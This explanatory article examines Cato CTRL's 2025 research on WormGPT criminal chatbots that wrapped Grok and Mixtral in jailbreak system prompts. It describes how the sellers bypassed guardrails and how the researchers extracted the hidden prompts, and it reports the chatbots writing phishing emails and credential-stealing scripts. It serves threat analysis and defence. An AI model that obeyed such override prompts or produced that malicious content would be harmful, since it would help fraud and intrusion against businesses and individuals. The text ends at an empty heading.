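# Cato CTRL's 2025 research on WormGPT chatbots built on Grok and Mixtral

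## What was WormGPT, and how can a chatbot be built on another company's model?

In June 2025 Cato CTRL, the threat research team of the network security company Cato Networks, reported on two AI chatbots that sellers were offering to criminals under the name WormGPT. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, concluded that one ran on Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. Both sellers seem to have taken an existing model and given it hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules, rather than building a model from scratch.

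Vitaly Simonovich is a senior security researcher at Cato Networks who works mainly on the security of large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. Cato sells security and networking to businesses, and most of the defences his report recommends are Cato products. The company benefits when readers take the threat seriously, which is a reason to trust the report's test results more than its descriptions of the threat.

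WormGPT and its successors are criminal chatbots, AI chat services marketed to people who want help with fraud, malware or intrusion. A buyer can learn very little from the service's name about its backend model, the language model that produces the answers. This was already a problem with the first WormGPT.

### The first WormGPT

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Hack Forums user with the alias "Last" announced that he was developing a chatbot called WormGPT. Hack Forums is an English-language site with a busy market in cybercrime tools. ChatGPT was of limited use to many people there because of its guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Last promised a service without these guardrails. *Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 study by the security firm TrendAI, then called Trend Micro, lists his other selling points: fast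 and stable replies, no limit on length and a strong focus on privacy. WormGPT went on sale in June.

According to TrendAI, a subscription to the first WormGPT cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private setup cost €5,000. Simonovich gives a monthly range of €60 to €100. Press coverage of the 2025 chatbots includes similar figures. For example, CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* gives €550 a year and €5,000 for a private setup as the going rate for the newer tools. It is safest to treat both figures as the first WormGPT's prices, because TrendAI had recorded them two years earlier and Simonovich's own report includes them in its history of the original.

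The chatbot became widely known in July through a test by SlashNext, a company that sells email security. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) dates SlashNext's report to 13 July. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker who worked with the company, got access through a forum and asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice, a kind of fraud investigators call business email compromise. Kelley described the result as "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning" in a post that Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) reprinted. This is thin evidence, because the post describes only one email, doesn't compare it with what other chatbots would have written, and ends by offering readers a demonstration of SlashNext's product against this kind of fraud.

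On 8 August 2023, the investigative reporter Brian Krebs identified the man behind the alias Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto in Portugal. Krebs on Security (2023) traced Last's older forum pseudonyms to Morais's Instagram account. Morais told Krebs that about 200 customers had paid so far, that he had done only 30 to 35 percent of the work himself, and that he wanted to make WormGPT respectable. It had already begun to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and he was working on blocking business email compromise too. Meanwhile, Last was still telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus products would miss. Sales stopped the day the article appeared, and the seller blamed the media attention.

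Which model WormGPT ran on is less certain than most retellings suggest. Its seller, Morais, told Krebs that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. The research group EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021. The model has 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own hardware. Morais also claimed that his team had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a chosen set of examples, with an emphasis on malware. He kept the examples secret.

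No source that repeats these claims describes inspecting the model or its training data. Kelley wrote that WormGPT was "allegedly" trained on malware-related material. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, likewise attributes the fine-tuning to the creator's public claims. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) surveyed criminal chatbots on sale in 2023 but left the entry for WormGPT's technical basis blank because they had paid for access and never received it. TrendAI thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model anyone had advertised on Hack Forums, but did not know what data it was trained on. In 2025, Simonovich stated without qualification that WormGPT was based on GPT-J.

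The claim may well be true. In 2022 the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the same model on millions of posts from a 4chan message board, so a small team could have done the job. Still, Last had a commercial reason to make the claim. He told buyers that WormGPT was a fully customised system, not just an interface to a jailbroken ChatGPT, which he called unreliable. He was more modest when he spoke to Krebs, saying that anyone who tested WormGPT could see "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from the size of its dataset.

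### Three ways to offer a criminal chatbot

Morais names the main alternatives to training a model. A seller can run a model that someone else has released, or pass customers' messages to one that another company operates.

Training a new model from scratch is the expensive route. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, a 2024 follow-up to the earlier study, found no further attempt at a real criminal model after WormGPT and attributed this to the cost of the computing power and skilled labour required. Fine-tuning costs much less, particularly with methods that adjust only a small part of the parameters, but it starts from an existing model and so overlaps with the second route.

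The second route is to download an open-weight model and run it. A seller who wants no refusals can pick an uncensored model, one that its makers released without guardrails or that someone has altered to remove them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, derive from one another and from known datasets. They used these links to classify 11,598 of the models as uncensored, and tests on a random sample of 84 confirmed the label every time. The total is not a count of criminal tools, since it includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary Mistral AI release that came without moderation and that users have downloaded more than 19 million times. The drawback for a seller is hardware. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* points out that larger models generally give better results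 but need more computing resources.

The third route avoids that cost. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI rent out their models through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. A seller can build a wrapper, a product that puts a new name and front end on such a model and passes customers' messages to it. The seller's main contribution is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a service's operator places before the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. Legitimate businesses also use system prompts, for example to keep a customer-service bot on topic. In a criminal wrapper, the system prompt contains a jailbreak, which is input that gets a model to act against its guardrails or its operator's instructions. The operator writes the jailbreak once, so customers don't need the skill to write their own.

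A wrapper can look like an original model from the outside. TrendAI's 2024 study describes BlackhatGPT, whose seller presented it as a new criminal model and supplied videos of it at work. The researchers opened a web address visible in one video and found only an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. *Malla* suggests that this was normal. Among the 212 criminal services and freely available projects that Lin and colleagues collected in 2023, prompting an existing model was the main method, well ahead of fine-tuning.

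These routes can be combined. A jailbreak in a system prompt works the same way on an open-weight model as on a rented one, and an open-weight model can also sit behind an API. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* notes that Grok runs on an API managed by xAI, whereas criminals can host Mixtral themselves. The Grok chatbot therefore fits the description of a wrapper, but whether the Mixtral one does depends on whose computers the model was running on.

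### One message through a wrapper

Customers reached both 2025 chatbots through the messaging app Telegram. Harmless services work the same way, so a harmless question can illustrate the process. Suppose a customer asks a Telegram bot running on Grok for 101 times 3, the sample question in xAI's *Chat Completions* reference.

1. The customer types the question into a chat with the bot. A bot is a Telegram account that software operates, and Telegram's *Bots* explains that its owner's server does the actual processing. Telegram passes the question to that server.
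2. The operator's server puts together a request to xAI. The system prompt comes first (in xAI's sample it is one sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant), and the customer's question follows. Labels mark which part comes from the operator and which from the user. The request also names the model, and it carries the operator's API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account.
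3. On xAI's servers, Grok processes the system prompt and the question together and generates an answer: "101 multiplied by 3 is 303."
4. The answer travels back to the operator's server, which can store it or change it before handing it to Telegram.
5. The customer sees the answer in the chat, under whatever name the operator has given the bot.

xAI's *Chat Completions* guide explains that the API keeps no memory of earlier requests. For the bot to follow a conversation, the operator has to resend the previous messages with each new question, with the system prompt still at the top, so the requests get longer. Simonovich told The Record that the criminal version likewise adds each customer's prompt to a conversation that already contains the system prompt.

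A criminal wrapper differs from a legitimate one essentially only in what its system prompt tells the model to do. Grok's parameters stay as xAI trained them. Its guardrails also remain, and the jailbreak has to overcome them with every request, so an update to the model can suddenly break the service. Simonovich told The Record that his finding was not a vulnerability in Grok or Mixtral. That seems right if "vulnerability" means a software flaw, but a model that drops its refusals because an operator tells it to has weak guardrails by any ordinary standard.

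Customers can't see the operator's system prompt, but the model receives it in the same input as their messages, so a cleverly worded message may get the model to repeat it. Cato CTRL relied on this weakness when it tested the two chatbots.

Who can see what along the way differs a good deal:

| Party | Sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Own messages, the answers, the bot's name | System prompt, backend model, API account |
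| Operator | Everything the customer sends, the customer's Telegram name and picture, the system prompt, the answers | The customer's phone number, unless the customer shares it |
| Telegram | The chat between customer and bot | System prompt, the request to the provider |
| Provider (here xAI) | System prompt, all messages in the request, the operator's account | The customer's Telegram identity |

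The operator can see the most about a user. Telegram's privacy policy, in the passage that ConductAtlas quotes, lets bots receive a user's screen name, username and profile pictures, and Telegram's *Standard Bot Privacy Policy* adds any messages and files the user chooses to send. Telegram also stores ordinary chats on its own servers, according to its *Apple Privacy Labels Explained*. TrendAI found that criminals avoid using ChatGPT directly because they fear being tracked. A wrapper keeps their names from the model's provider, but it leaves records of their plans with Telegram and with an operator who is a stranger and sells to criminals.

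The provider receives the full text of the jailbreak and of the conversation, but sees all the operator's customers as one account. xAI's reference now includes an optional field for identifying the individual user behind a request, so that xAI can attribute a violation to that person instead of the API key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a similar identifier. An operator whose whole business breaks the rules has little reason to identify its users honestly.

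Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory search for such system prompts and revoke the keys behind them, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral AI could not do this to an operator who runs Mixtral on private hardware, because the requests never reach the company. If the operator rents Mixtral from a hosting firm, that firm receives the system prompt and can close the account.

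## What did Cato CTRL find, and how did it test the two chatbots?

Cato CTRL wanted to know whether criminals had started training their own uncensored models. By then, sellers were using the name WormGPT as a brand for uncensored chatbots. The team got access to two of these chatbots, tested them, and then tried to make each one reveal its backend model. Simonovich does not say whether Cato paid for access.

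### The adverts

Both sellers advertised on BreachForums, an underground forum that criminals have kept reviving after police takedowns, according to The Record. A user called xzin0vich posted first, on 26 October 2024. CyberScoop gives the subject line as "WormGPT / 'Hacking' & UNCENSORED AI". The advert itself was tamer, offering a language model focused on "cyber security and hacking issues", mentioning defensive measures as well as attacks, and disclaiming legal responsibility for anything users did. xzin0vich also had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, but Simonovich does not say how many of them paid.

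A user called keanu advertised the other chatbot on 25 February 2025. Cato named the two chatbots after their sellers, xzin0vich-WormGPT and keanu-WormGPT.

Simonovich writes that xzin0vich took subscriptions and one-time payments, but his text gives no prices for either chatbot. The prices of €550 and €5,000 that some press reports give for them are those of the first WormGPT. CyberScoop attributed the figures to Simonovich, so the error may be his or the reporter's. The Record described them as typical of the later tools in general, and SC Media's *Cybercriminals sell modified AI on BreachForums*, citing The Record, shortened this to "up to $5,000". Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* correctly attributes the prices to the first WormGPT. The error matters a little because CyberScoop also reports Simonovich's suggestion that people who pay such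 sums probably want to make a profit. That may be true of the customers in 2025, but no known price supports it.

### Three requests

Cato gave each chatbot the same three requests. The first was "Who are you?" CyberScoop reports that keanu-WormGPT called itself an "Uncensored Assistant" and otherwise described its purpose in positive, uncontroversial terms.

The second request was for a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away something such as a password. The third was for a script to collect credentials from a Windows 11 computer. Cato asked for it in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows and is used by administrators for routine work. A working script of this kind would let an intruder who already had access to one machine gather logins for other machines.

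Both chatbots complied with both malicious requests. Simonovich also set out to check the quality of the answers, but he concluded only that each chatbot "can produce malicious content". He published the answers as screenshots and does not report running the scripts. The tests therefore show that the chatbots would attempt such work, but give much less evidence of how well they did it.

### The evidence for Grok

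Simonovich next used jailbreaks against the chatbots themselves, this time to get the models past the sellers' instructions.

With keanu-WormGPT this took place in three stages:

1. The chatbot answered that Grok powered it.
2. A few days later, Cato got it to reveal its system prompt. The prompt gave the chatbot its character and told it to bypass Grok's guardrails.
3. After a few more days, Cato recovered a different system prompt. The seller had tried to add instructions against revealing it.

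CyberScoop's shorter account combines these stages and adds that the jailbreak let Simonovich see the first 200 tokens the system had processed. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. The system prompt comes first in each request, so one would expect to find it in those first tokens.

The changed prompt shows that somebody was maintaining the service while Cato was testing it, and could alter its behaviour within days by editing text. keanu may have noticed Cato's questions and reacted to them, although Simonovich does not claim this. The new instructions failed, since Cato recovered the prompt that contained them.

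Simonovich first writes that keanu-WormGPT "appears to be a wrapper on top of Grok", but a few lines later he states as fact that the seller was using the Grok API.

The claim that the Grok-based chatbot used xAI's API is an inference, since identifying the model as Grok doesn't show whose computers it runs on. At the time, people could run one version of Grok without xAI's servers. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* announced the release of the weights (the trained parameters) of an early model with 314 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 628 gigabytes of memory. This was also a base model, which xAI had not tuned for dialogue or any other particular use. A seller who wanted a Telegram chatbot would have had to tune it for dialogue first, and it would have had few guardrails for a system prompt to bypass. The API is therefore much more likely, although Cato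 reports no network traffic or account details that would confirm it.

### The evidence for Mixtral

Cato also recovered the system prompt of xzin0vich-WormGPT, which named the backend model in an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model" would. Simonovich considered whether the line was left over from an earlier version or planted to mislead. He rejected both explanations because the chatbot, when prompted further, gave its configuration as two active experts per token and eight key-value heads.

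*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral as a model with 32 layers, each containing eight separate blocks of parameters called experts. When a token reaches a layer, that layer's router scores the eight experts and picks the two with the highest scores. Suppose it picks the third and the seventh and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer's output is then 0.6 times the third expert's result plus 0.4 times the seventh's, and the other six experts do not process that token. The next layer has its own router, which makes a new selection. The model therefore has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on any one token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern.

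Key-value heads are part of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. For each token, the model computes keys, which work rather like labels, and values, which hold the content that later tokens can use. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token's queries with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to take in. Each layer of Mixtral makes 32 such comparisons in parallel, each called a head. If every head had its own keys and values, the model would have to store 32 sets per token in each layer. Mixtral stores eight sets, each shared by four heads, which cuts the storage to a quarter. systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* explains that this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory and reduces data movement during text generation.

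The chatbot's figures of two experts per token and eight key-value heads match those that Jiang and colleagues published for Mixtral. But xAI published the same figures for Grok-1, so the main evidence that the chatbot runs on Mixtral is its system prompt.

Simonovich concluded with "high confidence" that Mixtral powered the chatbot, but he did not say which of Mistral AI's two Mixtral models it was. He also thought the seller had "likely" fine-tuned the model on illicit data, though in his closing remarks he called this only a possibility. He reported no test for fine-tuning, and neither the system prompt's reference to Mixtral nor the two figures are evidence either way.

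The Mixtral chatbot may not have needed fine-tuning. When Mistral AI released the model, it warned in *Mixtral of experts* (2023) that, without a prompt to restrain it, Mixtral "will just follow whatever instructions are given". Mistral AI's *Model weights* also describes the company's open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users can work out moderation for themselves. The Record called both models jailbroken, but the word suits the Grok chatbot better, because keanu had to defeat xAI's guardrails, whereas xzin0vich started from a model whose maker had left most of the safeguards to whoever deployed it.

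### What xAI and Mistral AI could do

xAI already had rules against a service like keanu's when the advert appeared. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 2 January, prohibits hacking, phishing and fraud, and forbids users to circumvent safeguards without the company's approval. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2024) for business and developer accounts make the account holder responsible for the people who use its product. They also allow xAI to suspend access immediately if an account's use raises suspicion of misuse or illegal activity. xAI did not need to prove a crime or find out who keanu was. Once it had identified the account, it could cut off the chatbot and every customer behind it.

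Finding the account is harder. The recovered system prompt would have been a good lead, but Simonovich does not say whether Cato passed it to xAI. Also, keanu rewrote the prompt within days, so a search for the exact wording of the first version could have missed the second. Old records might not have helped either. Under its terms, xAI deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it has flagged them as possible violations or the law requires it to keep them, so unflagged conversations from February would have been gone by the time Cato published on 17 June 2025. A seller who loses one account can also try to open another.

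The company has since made its rules more specific. Its current *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), published under its new name, SpaceXSI, expressly bans jailbreaking, reselling the service, and running websites that sell prohibited outputs. Such rules do little if violations go undetected. Five days after the policy took effect, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers had traced another criminal chatbot, Kriminal.ai, to Grok.

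Mistral AI had less control over its model than xAI did. It published Mixtral's weights in December 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the company says permits use "without any constraints". It cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or add new guardrails to them, whereas xAI can change the model behind its API for every customer at once.

Who could have stopped xzin0vich's copy depends on where it was running, which Cato does not say. Private hardware was a realistic option. According to Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*, the smaller model needs about 94 gigabytes of graphics memory at 16-bit precision, which is more than an ordinary gaming card has but within reach of a business with paying customers. Compressed versions need less. A rented server was also realistic, since Mistral AI's release post pointed developers to software for running Mixtral in the cloud. Mistral AI would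 have had the same power over an account as xAI only if xzin0vich used Mistral AI's own API.

That arrangement became less likely during 2025, because Mistral AI retired the smaller Mixtral on 30 March. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x22B* gives the same date for the larger one. The retirement came after both adverts and before Cato's report, but Simonovich does not date his tests, so it does not rule out the use of Mistral AI's servers. It did not affect downloaded copies, and the company still offers the weights of both models under the same licence.

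xAI could have cleared up some of this by checking its accounts for keanu's system prompt, and Mistral AI could have done so by looking for xzin0vich among its API customers. CyberScoop emailed both companies for comment but had no answer by the time it published. The Record asked repeatedly and got no response. Neither outlet could report whether xAI had found or closed keanu's account.

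## How strong is Cato's evidence?

Cato observed both chatbots write a phishing email and attempt a credential-stealing script. It inferred the backend models from the chatbots' answers and recovered system prompts, without observing the models directly. The evidence for fine-tuning and for harm is even weaker.

### A model's statement about itself

keanu-WormGPT's answer that it ran on Grok is weak evidence on its own, because a language model can't look up its own name. It answers from its training text, from any further training that taught it an identity, and from whatever the system prompt contains.

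Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models with a pool of 77 questions about their identity. Seven models (25.93 percent) misidentified themselves at least once. About 63 percent of the errors concerned who had created the model, and models hardly ever gave a wrong name when asked directly what they were. Because these models wrote differently from the models they claimed to be, Li and colleagues attributed the errors to hallucination (making things up) rather than copying. Their sample included neither Grok nor Mixtral.

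Cato used jailbreaks to get its answer, so a study of models under pressure is more relevant. In *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), an AI agent questioned 16 models through puzzles, fictional scenes and other indirect requests, with up to three follow-ups when a model's answer was evasive. Each model had 90 or 120 conversations, and the share containing a direct false claim ranged from 0 to 82 percent across models. Another AI model graded the conversations, and a manual check of some verdicts found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but the gap between the best and worst models is very large.

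Two results favour Cato. Grok-4.1-fast scored close to zero, and the false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If keanu's chatbot ran on another company's model and misidentified itself, "Grok" would have been an unusual mistake. However, Grok-4.1-fast is newer than anything keanu could have used before Cato published, and versions of the same model can differ a lot. For example, Kimi-K2.5 made direct false claims in 61 percent of conversations and its successor in 11 percent.

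The system prompt is a bigger problem. If keanu's prompt mentioned Grok by name, a different model given the same prompt might also have answered "Grok", so the chatbot's answer and its prompt wouldn't be independent evidence.

### What a recovered prompt can prove

A system prompt is better evidence because it shows how the seller set up the service, but the model may have invented the text. Lin and colleagues measured this risk on 143 malicious chatbots with visible prompts, hosted on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms for building chatbots on existing models. Their extraction method succeeded in 93.01 percent of cases. The recovered texts were close to the originals but not always exact, scoring 0.88 for wording and 0.83 for meaning on scales where 1 is a perfect match. The method also produced prompts for 54 of 55 chatbots whose prompts were hidden.

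Most of the chatbots in that study ran on GPT-3.5, and Cato had no true prompt to compare with its results. Even so, the leaked prompts seem unlikely to be outright inventions. keanu's rewritten prompt added a rule against leaks, as one would expect from a real seller who had noticed the first leak.

Even a genuine prompt doesn't prove which model was running. The operator selects the model in a separate part of the API request and can change it without updating the prompt. This could easily have happened with Mixtral. If xzin0vich was renting it from Mistral AI, the service had to switch to another model or provider when the company retired the model in March 2025, and the line about "the standard Mixtral model" may have been left in the prompt.

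Sellers also borrow prompts. When Lin and colleagues partly recovered the prompt of a service called EscapeGPT, they found that a similar jailbreak was already public. xzin0vich may also have copied a prompt that someone else wrote for Mixtral. Deliberate deception is possible too, since a seller who rents a model from a strict provider has a motive to name a different one. Nothing in Cato's report suggests this happened.

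The operator may also be mistaken about which model the chatbot uses. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 access points they checked, 11 failed an identity test. Two that the resellers sold as GPT-5 gave answers matching GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The audit covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so it gives no failure rate for Grok or Mixtral. It does show that a criminal who buys cheap access to "Grok" could unknowingly name the wrong model in the prompt.

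### The Mixtral figures

Simonovich ruled out a leftover or misleading prompt using figures for experts and key-value heads that were already public. Jiang and colleagues had listed them in a table of the model's dimensions in January 2024, nine months before xzin0vich's advert.

A model can't inspect its own configuration, and the number of key-value heads doesn't normally appear in its input text. A correct answer therefore has to come from the training text, the prompt, the conversation or a guess. Once the prompt had mentioned Mixtral, any model trained on text about Mixtral could have supplied the figures.

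A newer model may even have had an advantage in stating the smaller Mixtral's dimensions, because it could have learned them from the paper published in January 2024. The smaller Mixtral dates from December 2023, too early to have learned from that paper.

The figures would also have been easy to guess. Jiang and colleagues compare Mixtral's design with GShard, an earlier one that also sends tokens to a second expert. They took most of the remaining architecture from Mistral 7B, so eight key-value heads would fit that model as well. Grok-1 also uses two experts per token and eight key-value heads. Cato obtained the answer under what Simonovich calls simulated "duress", which encourages a plausible reply even if the model has no true one to give. The answer's label for the number of experts also differs from the one in the published table, so the answer looks more like a reconstruction than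 a copy of a configuration file.

The figures also can't distinguish between versions of Mixtral. The base model and the version tuned to follow instructions have the same architecture. Jiang and colleagues' paper covers only the smaller Mixtral, so a match with its table doesn't rule out the larger one.

### Stronger tests

Lin and colleagues had better evidence for some of the services they studied. They obtained the source code of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT and read which OpenAI model each one called. For services that ran on websites, they monitored network traffic. EscapeGPT's traffic contained a field naming GPT-3.5-turbo, but they treated this as a clue, not proof, because the seller ran the server and could have put any name in that field.

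To settle three such cases, they trained a classifier to identify models by their answers. They gave 20 malicious coding requests to six candidate models, repeating each request six times at each of 21 randomness settings, which produced 15,114 usable answers. In testing, the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87 percent of the answers it attributed to a model came from that model, and it identified about 87 percent of each model's answers. Its results for the three services matched the services' own descriptions or the traffic clues, so these criminal chatbots' descriptions of their backends were accurate. The method's main weakness is that it always picks one of the six candidates, even if the service runs on a different model.

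Researchers call this approach black-box fingerprinting because the tester sees only questions and answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) treats a fingerprint as the product of both the model and its configuration, including the system prompt. A prompt that gives Grok a criminal persona could therefore make its answers look less like ordinary Grok's.

The audit of resellers also measured the error rates of two fingerprinting methods, using six access points whose backends the researchers knew:

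| Method | Correct decisions | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, which compares answers to selected questions with those of known models | 96% | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing, which checks statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same source | 88.33% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These are good results, but the researchers say that a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running. A dishonest provider can also prepare for the test. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned weaker models to pass as stronger ones. This works because testers can ask only a limited number of questions and often use simple classifiers. It is less of a concern with keanu, who was trying to hide the system prompt and had little to gain from a convincing imitation of Grok.

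Shortcuts are less reliable. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) compared the number of tokens that different services reported for the same texts. The method correctly classified all 12 pairs used to develop it. In a new set of 12, only six pairs gave usable data, and the method identified just two of the four usable pairs from the same model family.

A customer can't run several of these tests through a Telegram bot, because they can't see the operator's source code or the traffic between the operator and the model's provider. They see token counts only if the operator passes them on. They can still compare the bot's answers with those of known models, although the operator may limit the number of messages or edit the replies. Simonovich does not report making this comparison, even though both models were available.

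### Fine-tuning on illicit data

Cato offers no direct evidence that xzin0vich fine-tuned Mixtral on illicit data, and the model's weak safeguards are enough to explain why the chatbot helps with crime. The recovered prompt is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because it instructs the model to answer in a "WormGPT mode" and not as standard Mixtral would. That instruction would be less necessary if training had already changed the model's behaviour, although sellers can combine fine-tuning with such prompts.

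Showing that the chatbot answered differently from ordinary Mixtral would not prove fine-tuning either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, resold versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test but answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82 percent for the official version. The researchers suspect the resellers cut the model's reasoning time to save money. Even proof of fine-tuning would not show who did it or with what data, since xzin0vich could have downloaded an uncensored version of Mixtral that someone else had made for harmless purposes.

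### Harm to victims

Simonovich calls the chatbots a new security risk for businesses, but he names no victim and no attack that used either of them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on economic policy, makes a stronger claim in its online monitor of AI incidents. *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* labels the matter an "AI incident", the monitor's category for harm that has already happened, and describes the harm as "ongoing".

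The OECD monitor's entry does not independently confirm Cato's findings. The page labels its summary and reasoning as AI-generated and carries a warning not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members. In the reasoning, harm is inferred from the tools being active and available on underground forums. Most of the 13 articles listed in the entry relay Cato's report, and none of the attached explanations identifies a victim. On this evidence, the entry would have been better labeled a "hazard", the monitor's term for potential harm.

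Harm from criminal chatbots is difficult to trace. Lin and colleagues generated malicious content with the services in their study, then searched for real-world copies. They found no match in a large database of malware reports, 71 phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages. This is weak evidence that criminals were not using the services, because a chatbot can write something different each time and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

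A chatbot's willingness to help also doesn't show that its help works. Lin and colleagues ran 22 programs that the services had written to exploit two known software flaws, and all of them failed. In a separate test, people recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails that predated ChatGPT. These services used models from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show what a chatbot built on Grok could do in 2025.

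### How far to trust each claim

| Claim | Judgement | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots complied with malicious requests | Well established | Only two such requests each, with no report of running the scripts |
| keanu-WormGPT ran on Grok | Very likely | The answer and the prompt may not be independent |
| keanu used xAI's API | Likely | An inference, with no traffic or account data |
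| xzin0vich-WormGPT ran on Mixtral | Likely, but short of Cato's "high confidence" | The prompt may be old or copied, and the figures add little |
| xzin0vich fine-tuned the model on illicit data | Unsupported | No test, and a simpler explanation is available |
| The chatbots harmed victims | Plausible but not shown | No known victim or attack |

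## What do the findings say about the market for criminal chatbots?

Sellers were already putting their own labels on other companies' models in 2023, so the "significant shift" that Cato described was mostly a change in what the name WormGPT meant. The first WormGPT was supposedly a custom model, but Cato told The Record that the two chatbots it tested in 2025 were "not bespoke models built from the ground up".

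### Criminal wrappers in 2023

For *Malla*, Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums for criminal chatbots on sale up to October 2023. They found 14 commercial services, and added 198 free projects from Poe and FlowGPT. They got hold of nine of the commercial services and worked out the backend model of seven:

| Service | Backend model | Price | Replies to coding requests that compiled | Status in March 2024 |
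|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% | Working |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 22% | Website gone |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 67% | Website gone |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 57% | Backend model retired |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | Backend model retired |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | Backend model retired |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | Working |

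Six of the seven services depended on OpenAI, which owns GPT-3.5 and the Davinci models. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed customers' requests to the older Davinci models without adding any instructions, because those models would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI retired both Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and the three chatbots that relied on them stopped working.

The free projects relied even more on OpenAI. Of the 198, 174 ran on GPT-3.5 and another 16 on Anthropic's Claude models. The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular projects with no criminal purpose. Lin and colleagues reported the projects to both platforms in late 2023, but 150 were still available the following March.

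keanu and xzin0vich had therefore found new suppliers for an old method. Cato's own research already showed a varied market. Six days before the WormGPT report, Cato Networks (2025) described Nytheon AI, a criminal service that let its customers choose from a wide range of models.

Sellers went on using "WormGPT" as a generic name after Cato's report, so test results for one WormGPT can't be assumed to apply to another. In late 2025, Unit 42 examined another service named WormGPT. Unit 42 called it WormGPT 4, the name of its Telegram channel, to distinguish it from other sites using the same brand.

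### What buyers pay for

The jailbreak itself is worth little. Lin and colleagues found that the services' output could be very similar to what free, public jailbreaks produce. Customers mainly pay for convenience, since the seller finds a jailbreak that works and replaces it when it fails. Sellers also attract customers by using a well-known name and promising privacy.

Buyers have few ways to judge a service before they pay. Prices in the 2023 market ranged from $5 to $199 a month, with no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, was worse than the $10 Evil-GPT at writing both malicious code and phishing emails. Only three of the 14 services offered a free trial. When the researchers asked the seller of another service, DarkBERT, what it could do, the seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them.

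Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but never received access, which the services had promised to email automatically. Forum users had similar complaints about WormGPT, but the pages advertising the services carried no scam reports. Cheated buyers can hardly go to the police, although Sophos' *AI in the underground* mentions that some forums arbitrate disputes between members.

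The WormGPT name could still bring in money. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two cryptocurrency addresses that the first WormGPT had used, and checked the amounts against its prices. The payments ran from 20 July to 12 September 2023, ending five weeks after the seller announced the end of the project. The online shop was still up in June 2024. Some of the buyers may have paid and received nothing, as the researchers did, so the payments are better evidence that the name attracted buyers than that those buyers were satisfied.

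### Xanthorox and the promise of privacy

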